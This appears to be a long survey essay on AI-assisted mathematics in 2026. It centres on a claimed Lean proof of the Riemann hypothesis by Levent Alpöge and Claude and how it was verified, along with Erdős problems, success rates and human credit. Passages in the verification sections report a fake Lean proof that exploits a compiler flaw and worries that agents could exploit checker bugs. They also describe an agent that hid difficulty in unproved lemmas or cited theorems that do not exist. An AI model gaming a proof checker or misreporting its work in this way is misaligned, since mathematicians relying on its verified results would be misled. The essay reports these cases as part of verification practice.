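|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 2¹²⁵⁰, about 10³⁷⁶ |
| APSP | n³ | n^2.9995 | 2²⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰² |
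| Multiplication | n log n | n × (log n)^(1 − ε) | 2 to the power 2^(2¹⁸²) |

For a million numbers, the saving on 3SUM would be about 1%, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that the constant factors are "enormous". They expect the exponents to improve, partly because the old reductions lose much of the saving. The reduction from APSP that they use keeps only a third of the saving, which didn't matter when its purpose was to show that a problem was hard.

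Majdoddin calculates how large a 3-SAT problem must be before Anthropic's proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms. In a favourable case, with as many rules as switches, the problem needed more than 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules, and his improvements lower that number to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶. Szeider finds in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every setting if there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules.

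Majdoddin estimates that, even with better constants, no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion as Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Fortnow predicts that the new method will never beat the programs engineers use for such problems, which learn a new rule from every dead end.

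## The Riemann hypothesis: months of expert work with Claude and a proof only in Lean

OpenAI's October proof confined the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function to the middle three quarters of the critical strip. The Riemann hypothesis places them all on the critical line, at real part 1/2. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, wrote in a four-page note that he believed he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He released the proof only as Lean code.

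### Seventeen million lines and no paper

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files in 14 parts, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. Its five final theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians also use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much wider families of functions, which the archive doesn't cover.

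Alpöge said that a prose version, drafted with Claude, ran past 250,000 pages and was unfit to publish. Thomas Bloom remarked that this length surprised him more than the claim. Three days later Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The real figure was 60,000 pages. He said he had stopped caring about length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

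### How Alpöge and Claude worked

The note's timeline covers just under six weeks, from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's October release, to 16 November. Torres summarizes a Quanta Magazine report describing months of repeated, expert-guided work, in contrast to the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. The longer period makes sense if it includes earlier work, since Alpöge had examined Claude's August theorem about zeta zeros and had spent much of the year working on fluid equations with the help of AI.

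Golden (2026) reports in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that Alpöge credits Claude with the proof's decisive idea and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits to publishing "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and he can't yet explain the whole proof. He therefore played a much larger role than Jarred Sumner, who had mostly encouraged Claude in August, but this account of how he and Claude divided the work is his own.

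The proof was finished late on Sunday, 15 November. Alpöge then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to announce it, because the company was about to go public. The note appeared the day after the stock-market debut. Alpöge says the cynical reading of this timing is false.

### The route through the primes

The note traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations modulo a prime p. For example, y² = x³ − x has 7 solutions modulo 5. For any odd p, the number of solutions to this equation differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 4.5 for p = 5. The square root corresponds to the 1/2 in Riemann's hypothesis.

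Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has each solution as a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is repeated at least 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions.

Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Claude proposed imitating one with a long chain of theta lifts, each turning a highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million needs on the order of 1,000 lifts.

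These lifts help to prove a ceiling on certain sums over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide to the Lean code, plots the simplest such sum:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The last two terms cancel the main growth of the sum. G(10) is about 1.861. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) never differs from log 2π, about 1.838, by much more than 0.046√y.

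*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps:

1. For any small ε > 0, the proof builds combinations of such sums that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε). It doesn't show this for every x, only throughout certain windows from Y to Y^(3/2), such as 10,000 to a million, with Y as large as one likes.
2. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave to the sum whose height grows like x^0.6. The wave rises as well as falls, so in a late enough window it should break through a ceiling of, say, x^0.51. The proof uses high derivatives of a transform of the sum to detect it. Since ε can be as small as one likes, no zero can lie to the right of the critical line.
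3. Zeros off the line come in mirror pairs, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the ceiling. The other two steps use familiar kinds of argument, and Lean has checked them separately with the ceiling assumed. The archive's proof of the ceiling combines many areas of number theory that had rarely been used together. Torres cites a remark in Quanta Magazine by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician, but this fits what specialists said about the unit distance and quasi-Riemann proofs.

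### A real and a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean had been used for a proof of this size before. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year closing a gap that a reviewer's question had exposed in an earlier version. In 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, tested how far Claude could get in formalizing the proof. Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so it had to supply every missing step in Lean but didn't have to discover a new argument.

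Anthropic reports that dozens of agents finished in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others, so they could see what to prove next and work in parallel. The finished proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng's mathematical input was limited to occasionally setting priorities, such as asking for a certain theorem of Barry Mazur's to be proved soon.

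Trail of Bits then produced its fake proof of the same theorem in a few lines, which shows why acceptance by Lean needs a closer look. The proof uses a function that extracts part of a text. For a single character at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean can evaluate the function either way, so it proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from such a contradiction. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by x − y gives x = y for any two numbers.

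This flaw was outside Lean's kernel. The trick works only if the proof also relies on Lean's compiler, and Lean records that reliance as an extra axiom. Anyone who printed the list of axioms behind the fake proof would have seen it.

A bug in the kernel is more dangerous, because no list of axioms would reveal it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such bugs in 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless asked, but nobody could read 17 million lines to rule it out.

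On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's note, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out Kevin Buzzard's four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. Buzzard had OpenAI's October release in mind, but the Lean and Mathlib communities used the questions as their checklist for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Is the statement right?

Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert quickly notices such an error in two lines of code, but it is much harder to find when the statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions. The startup Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, depends on about 5,600 such lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them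 carefully.

Sometimes the Lean code is correct but proves something other than the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 of the 290 October results with Lean code where the code doesn't state that theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case because its statement was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalized the theory of the zeta function and included the statement. In that statement, every complex number s where zeta is 0 has real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but must still have some value in Lean. Experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, so the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct.

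### Does the code compile?

Lean has to work through every file without an error for the code to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, he ran it in a sandbox, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

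Compiling the Riemann archive took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon were among the first to compile it. By the next day dozens of people had done so, and all got the same exported proof, a plain file of logical steps with no runnable code.

### Does it prove that statement?

A large library can redefine familiar terms. If it defined the zeta function as the constant 1, which has no zeros, a theorem that looked like the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true.

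To rule this out, the communities added a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs, one of them called Comparator, showed that this statement exactly matches the theorem that Alpöge's library proves. Volunteers also confirmed that the archive's copy of Mathlib is byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

The proof also must not assume its conclusion. A search found no "sorry" placeholders. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, whereas the trick used in the fake Fermat proof would have added a fourth.

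### Is the proof valid?

The usual defence against bugs in the checker is to run several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Lean's own kernel rechecked all 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, went through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five results depend. Checkers written in C# and Java also accepted the proof.

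Independent programs could still share a flaw if Lean's logic had one. To address this as well, Breitner asked Claude on 30 July to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use because it had to construct and keep track of so many extra statements.

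He abandoned that program, but part of the work was useful for con-leche, which he had just finished when Alpöge published his note. Con-leche comes with a single proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false proof, so it doesn't justify each proof separately. Con-leche and con-ron, another checker with such a guarantee, both accepted the Riemann proof.

On 21 November, one day after the release, the communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the odds of anything being "fishy" were about zero. A few of the longest checks were still running the next morning, including parts of the Comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for. By 26 November, a shorter proof of the same five theorems had passed the strictest version of the Comparator test, with six kernels accepting it. Anyone who still doubts the Riemann hypothesis would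 now have to doubt either set theory or several unrelated programs at once.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers started shortening the archive right away. Jay reports that only 6.6% of it is the final argument, while the rest builds the tools, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. But automatic deletion of unused code could remove only about 8% of the archive, and the trimmed version never compiled. The proof as written needed the remaining code, so somebody had to rewrite the proof to shorten it further.

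On 25 November Luke Sernau and other researchers at Anthropic, working with Claude, published such a rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original, so Alpöge had been right that most of the original was unnecessary. This edition compiles in one to two hours on a 12-core machine if Mathlib is already installed. The other edition has about 300,000 lines and is meant for readers, with explanations and a guide to the files.

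Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the original corresponds to 250,000. With the real figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. That is probably too low, since a line of compact code does more than a line of the original, but specialists can read a proof of that length.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has gone furthest in turning the proof into prose. With Claude, Codex and Gemini, he wrote a working guide that covers only the zeta function. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to 13 hypotheses stated in classical language. It works out the simplest case in full but doesn't prove any of the 13 outright. Much of the hard part of the argument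 therefore still exists only in Lean.

### A certificate without an explanation

A Lean check establishes that a theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true, partly so that they can use the same reasoning on other problems. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University accepts the result because the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, but says he still has to work to understand it.

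Other mathematicians can use the theorem before they understand its proof. Volunteers combined it with an existing formalization of its equivalence to Robin's inequality, and so proved that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. Thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

Whether a proof is readable doesn't determine whether it is correct. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. But about eight hours after posting it, according to Torres, Vakil noted that readers had found problems with the help of AI models.

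De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean archive doesn't count as one. Their definition is too strict, because the archive could become a proof next year if somebody explained it, without a line of it changing. Benjamin Friedman objects more modestly in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified but considers this basically an appeal to authority, because he hasn't convinced himself. A sceptic can rerun the compact proof on a good desktop computer, but that won't provide the kind of conviction Friedman means.

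Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and he plans a proper write-up and talks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved hours after his announcement. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the announcement had "historic significance" but expected the path to real understanding to be "long and difficult". As of 25 November, the institute had still not recognized the proof, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

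## Which kinds of problems were solved

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it, whereas Knuth's cycle problem was a few weeks old when Claude solved the odd case. The table below compares these with the year's other main results, including three from July and August that Liu lists in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). All three came from work with Claude:

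- a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says roughly that a polynomial map can't send two points to the same place if it stretches space by the same factor everywhere
- a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions
- a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which is a consistent way to describe it with complex coordinates

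| Problem | Form of the answer | Field | Age in years | What a computer can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth's cycle problem | Construction | Graph theory | Under 1 | Any single m |
| Erdős Problem 728 | General proof | Number theory | 30 or more | Any single n |
| Erdős Problem 1196 | General proof | Number theory | 60 | Finite sets, though the claim is about a limit |
| Unit distance conjecture | Counterexample | Discrete geometry | 80 | Small arrangements, which don't show the effect |
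| Jacobian conjecture | Counterexample | Algebraic geometry | 87 | The complete answer |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Construction | Combinatorics | 21 as the smallest open case | The complete answer |
| Six-dimensional sphere | Construction | Geometry | 79 | No small cases |
| Ten August results | Constructions, disproofs and bounds | From coding theory to operator algebras | 10 or more | Varies |
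| Navier–Stokes, with and without a force | Counterexamples | Fluid equations | 26 as a prize problem | Approximate flows |
| October release | 78 counterexamples in 372 groups | Most broad areas | Varies | Varies |
| 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT | Algorithms | Computer science | 27 for the 3-SAT assumption | Correct output, but not the gain in speed |
| Riemann hypothesis and its weaker forms | General proofs | Number theory | 167 | One zero at a time |

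### Answers that a computer can test

One explanation for AI's success is that models do well when a program can quickly test their answers. This fits Knuth's problem, where Claude could discard a wrong rule as soon as it failed for some small m. It also fits older systems such as AlphaEvolve, where Liu says the model proposes answers and a program scores them.

A computer can test something about most of the problems in the table, but the test settles only two of them, the Jacobian conjecture and the Hadamard matrix. For the matrix, the computer compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a moment. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object for a program to check.

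Models solved many problems of that kind, but only 78 of the 372 groups in the October release (21%) are counterexamples. Leech and colleagues describe most of the rest as general proofs. The share of answers that are easy to test isn't exactly 21%, because a counterexample can need a long proof, as those for the unit distance and Navier–Stokes problems did.

Proofs also outnumber disproofs in work with public models. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and August and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI. These papers report 510 full solutions to named open problems, 329 of them proofs and 181 disproofs. A language model assigned these labels based on the authors' own descriptions, so some of the solutions may be wrong or already known.

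A general proof is also easy to check if it is written in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes the Google DeepMind agent that solved nine Erdős problems in May by using Lean's error messages to revise its proofs. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing proofs and checking them, later solved the same nine. When the main agent failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma or relied on a theorem from the literature that turned out not to exist. Lean exposed both faults, which a plausible proof in ordinary prose could have hidden.

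Still, more than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean proof, and OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture weeks before anyone formalized the argument. So by the middle of the year, models could find proofs without an easy way to check them, although people still needed one to trust the proofs quickly.

### Known tools in new combinations

Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* describes the systems as "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature. Expert opinions on individual results largely support this, but experts differ a lot on how valuable the rehashing is.

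The Erdős solutions from the winter rank lowest. Kevin Barreto helped obtain the proof of Problem 728. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), which he co-wrote with Feng, Trinh and colleagues, he stresses that this proof and three others closely follow earlier human arguments. Google DeepMind's agent had found four new solutions of its own in December, but the team's experts judged that none of them would justify a research paper alone and that some were at the level of student exercises.

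The August result on quantum games is more substantial. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many parallel rounds falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds, but left open whether it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method, using tricks that he thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably know "in some collective fashion". He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much progress.

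Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended accepting the unit distance proof "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, Quanta Magazine reports. Number theorists already knew most of its ingredients, though. The quasi-Riemann proof also builds on known methods. It contains a new sieve, a method for sifting whole numbers by their divisors, but according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

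Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, looked for such differences by comparing AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI texts emphasized links between fields more, by 0.86 standard deviations, while the human papers explained their methods more fully, by 1.18 standard deviations. This fits the idea of recombination, but the study measured how people and models write up results, which may differ from how they find them.

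Recombination also involves more than recall. Erdős Problem 74 is whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though every finite part of it is almost two-colourable. Erdős and two colleagues expected such graphs to exist however strictly "almost" is defined. GPT-6 Astra proved that under a strict enough definition, three colours always suffice. It succeeded in all six attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among them. That would be unlikely if the model had merely remembered an obscure paper.

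The claim is broadly right about 2026, since none of these experts credits a model with a new theory, but it is a weak criticism. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve even a famously difficult problem, and human mathematicians get many of their results that way.

### Why the Erdős problems came first

From January to May, the main results were all in number theory, combinatorics, graph theory and discrete geometry. Most were on Erdős problems, which suit AI for several reasons.

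Some of these reasons are mathematical. Many Erdős problems need few definitions, so people can state them in Lean without first building a theory. Tsoukalas and colleagues also say that Mathlib is mature in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, and that proofs there often split into manageable parts.

Other reasons concern Bloom's list, which gathers questions that Erdős scattered over more than 1,000 papers. Jared Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that AI companies saw this single public collection as a ready-made benchmark. The problems also vary so much in difficulty that even an early model could solve a few.

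Many of the solved problems had received little attention. Feng and colleagues say the problems their agent resolved had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". For instance, a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, though its authors seemed unaware of the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team.

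These fields therefore led early partly because people chose to try the models on them. Where people used AI also affects the figures in the survey by Jin and colleagues, which found substantive AI use in 11.7% of preprints in combinatorics and 8.0% in number theory, but only 2.2% in the analysis of partial differential equations, a field that includes the Navier–Stokes equations. Less than three weeks after the survey ended, OpenAI's agents proved that a Navier–Stokes flow with an outside force can break down, though they had not yet proved this for a flow without one. A low share means that few mathematicians in a field had reported such use of AI, and we can infer little from it about what the strongest internal models could do there.

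The October release weakens the claim further. An early catalogue of part of the release has slightly more groups in theoretical computer science than in combinatorics. The release also contains the answer to Hilbert's question about equations in fractions, which belongs partly to logic, and a result in geometric analysis about four-dimensional sets that contain a line segment in every direction. These results show that the model's successes extended well beyond the fields where AI had started, but they can't show which fields are easiest for it, because OpenAI chose the problems.

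### Successes and attempts

Lists of solved problems also depend on what companies choose to announce. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". A model that solves ten problems out of ten is very different from one that solves ten out of 10,000, but a company can publish the same announcement for either.

Several projects have disclosed how many problems they tried.

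| Project | Problems tried | Solved | Share | How people or models chose the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 700 | 4, two of them in part | 0.6% | All those marked open on Bloom's list |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Erdős statements already available in Lean |
| Google DeepMind, May | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | Conjectures about integer sequences, picked by Gemini |
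| GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's benchmark | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | Bloom's choice of the hardest and most interesting |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372 groups, 63% of them in full | 9% | Not disclosed |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7 | 70% | Unpublished research problems with known proofs |

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because "solved" means something different in almost every row. The nine successes in May are Lean statements from seven Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depends on how one reads the word "density", and the other two are still open because the agent proved only some parts or a variant.

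*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the December project's 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include the nine older solutions. The remaining four is an upper limit on the number of new solutions. Feng and colleagues say this number was once nine and fell as people found older solutions.

The choice of problems matters at least as much. The agent did over three times as well on integer sequences as on Erdős problems, but Gemini had selected the sequence conjectures partly because they looked like good candidates for automated proof and weren't famous. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), 47% of these conjectures concern sequences whose catalogue entries contain no links or references. The 70% for First Proof is higher, but its organizers knew that each problem had a short proof, and they counted a problem as solved if any of four systems passed.

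Budgets differ too. Epoch AI allowed one attempt per problem, at up to $300. With more attempts and money, GPT-6 Astra solved three further problems, for a total of five. One was Erdős Problem 1, from 1931, about sets of numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 is such a set, but so is 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest number could be smaller only by a limited factor, and Astra proved him wrong in two of four attempts. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them.

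Google DeepMind's figure of a few hundred dollars per problem excludes the cost of the failed searches. If all 353 searches had cost $300 each, the nine solutions would have cost nearly $12,000 apiece, close to the $10,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom calculate for their benchmark.

Their 3% is the most trustworthy rate in the table because it counts every failure on a fixed list. It probably understates what models can do, since the budget may run out while a model is writing a correct argument in Lean. It is also already out of date, because in October OpenAI's internal model disproved one of the 68 statements, the claim that the plane needs exactly five colours if points at distance 1 must have different colours.

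### Where Knuth's problem fits

Knuth's problem is by far the newest in the first table, but new questions are common in AI-assisted work. Of the 329 open problems whose year Jin and colleagues could identify, 36 dated from 2026 and 68 from before 1990.

In other respects, Knuth's problem resembles the easier Erdős problems. Only Knuth and Stappers are known to have worked on it before Claude, and a specialist, Park, independently published a full solution in March. Feng and colleagues write that the right expert could easily have dealt with nearly all the Erdős questions their agent answered, and the same may be true here. Claude's rule is also short enough to fit in a six-row table, and 759 other rules of the same type would have worked equally well.

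But the rule covers infinitely many grids, and Knuth hadn't found such a rule after several weeks. That makes the problem harder than a student exercise, though experts hadn't spent decades on it, as they had on the unit distance conjecture.

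## What people contributed to each result

Knuth credits Claude with the rule for odd m, but he posed the question and later proved that the rule always works. Stappers gave Claude the question and kept the session going, and Morrison formalized Knuth's proof in Lean. Some later results needed much less human help, and others needed a different kind of help.

### Seven kinds of work

Someone has to choose the problem and write the prompt. During the run, people may steer the model or supply mathematical ideas. Afterwards, someone has to check the answer, prove any claims that have only passed tests, and explain the result.

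In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University of China proposes crediting people only for contributions that standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or taking responsibility for the mathematics. Any part of a paper that the tools can reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand.

This rule is hard to apply to Knuth's proof for odd m, because GPT-5.4 Pro, a public model, may have needed that proof to solve the harder even case without other help. The rule would seem to give Knuth little credit, since the model proved the even case within about a week of his proof. But Ho's prompt linked to Knuth's note, which already contained the proof, and the model's argument follows the visits to layer 0 just as Knuth's does.

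These tables show who did each job, whether or not a model could have done it. "Undisclosed" means the company hasn't published the information. A fuller account may exist for cells marked "unclear". The first table covers the work before and during the run.

| Result | Choosing the problem | Wording the prompt | Steering the run | Mathematical ideas from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth's problem, odd m | Knuth and Stappers | Knuth; Stappers added rules for keeping notes | Reminders and restarts by Stappers | None reported |
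| Knuth's problem, proof for even m | Ho | Ho | None reported | Possibly Knuth's proof for odd m |
| Erdős Problem 728 | Barreto | Barreto | Barreto asked for a stronger version | None, according to Barreto |
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI staff | OpenAI staff | None, according to OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI |
| Zeta zeros, August | Sumner | Sumner | Encouragement by Sumner | None reported |
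| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI staff, after a rumour | OpenAI staff, with Codex by Buckmaster's account | Staff moved agents and passed ideas between groups | Very little, according to OpenAI |
| October release | OpenAI staff; method undisclosed | OpenAI staff; undisclosed except for ten results | None for most results | Undisclosed for most results |
| 3SUM | Claude, while working on related problems from an Anthropic employee | Anthropic employee | None, according to Anthropic | None, according to Anthropic |
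| 3-SAT | Unclear | Unclear | None for Anthropic's version; unclear for OpenAI's | None for Anthropic's version; unclear for OpenAI's |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge | Alpöge, for weeks or months | Alpöge's starting analogy |

The second table covers the work after the run.

| Result | Checking | Proving what had only passed tests | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth's problem, odd m | Stappers, by testing; Morrison, in Lean | Knuth | Knuth |
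| Knuth's problem, proof for even m | Knuth called it "apparently flawless" | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Erdős Problem 728 | Aristotle, in Lean; forum users, for older solutions | Not needed | Sothanaphan |
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI staff and outside mathematicians; later Sol, in Lean | Not needed | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Zeta zeros, August | Subagents, Anthropic staff and two outside specialists; also in Lean | Not needed | Claude, then Alpöge and Furman |
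| Navier–Stokes with a force | GPT-6 Astra, in Lean | Not needed | OpenAI, in a paper of more than 160 pages |
| October release | Lean, for about 42% of main results; outside readers | Not needed | OpenAI's papers; outside mathematicians for a few results |
| 3SUM | Alman and Vassilevska Williams; an Anthropic model, in Lean | Not needed | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| 3-SAT | Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi for OpenAI's version; Lean for both | Not needed | Several mathematicians, with shorter proofs |
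| Riemann hypothesis | Volunteers, with Lean and other checkers | Not needed | Nobody in full |

Knuth's problem is the only one in the tables where a model produced a rule that passed its tests but had not yet been proved correct. The other results came with proofs, although some of the October proofs turned out to be wrong.

### Did people do less over the year?

Early in 2026, OpenAI's staff gave their model a good deal of guidance on First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems. OpenAI says that they sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Dent reports that by October, a single prompt to a single agent was enough for most of the results that OpenAI released.

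Human involvement in the main results did not decline steadily over the year. Barreto needed a second prompt for Problem 728 in January. Stappers had to remind Claude repeatedly in February, while Ho reported giving no further help after his request in March. The unit distance proof in May took one attempt without assistance. But in September, OpenAI's staff spent days managing the Navier–Stokes agents, and Alpöge worked closely with Claude before November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

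Comparing different models on the same problem is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a rule for even m in early March despite four hours of work and a useful suggestion from Stappers. Within days, one OpenAI model found a rule and another proved it. On 3SUM, an internal Claude model needed no human input, but two public models needed notes and papers from Vassilevska Williams.

These cases suggest that stronger models need less help with a given problem. But people also tried harder problems over the year, and the models again benefited from help on those, so a result's date alone is a poor predictor of how much people had to do.

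People contributed in very different ways to Anthropic's two results on the zeta function. Sumner, who is not a mathematician, contributed mostly encouragement to the August result. For the other result, Alpöge drew on long preparation. He had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful for it. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and in a description quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he "guided us to the right situation". Claude then proposed how long the chain of theta lifts should be, and Alpöge says it did tens of equally surprising things.

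It is unclear whether the full hypothesis needed more expertise than the August bound. Claude may have improved between August and November, and Alpöge could build on results that Sumner didn't have. A run with the same model and somebody like Sumner in Alpöge's place would show how much Alpöge's expertise mattered.

It is clearer that the work left for people after a run has grown. Knuth needed at most a few days to prove Claude's short rule and explain why it works. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from end to end. Lean now does much of the checking, but people still have to explain the proofs.

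### What "autonomous" leaves out

People use "autonomous" in at least two senses. First Proof's rules forbid mathematical input from humans. Claude's session on odd m may count as autonomous by that standard, because Stappers's reminders contained no mathematics. It would not count under a stricter standard that also forbids reminders and restarts. Neither standard covers what people did before the prompt or after the answer.

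Some of that earlier work is mathematics from previous decades. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca points out that every technique in the unit distance proof is older than the proof. Using known techniques doesn't make a run less autonomous, but the resulting paper should cite the people who developed them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper failed to cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose techniques it used.

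By November, the earlier work also included results from a competing company's AI. An OpenAI model helped indirectly with the Riemann proof, Anthropic's best-known result. Mowshowitz notes that the proof's timeline begins with a determinant that OpenAI published on 6 October. Alpöge writes that he immediately recognized OpenAI's argument about Landau–Siegel zeros as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros.

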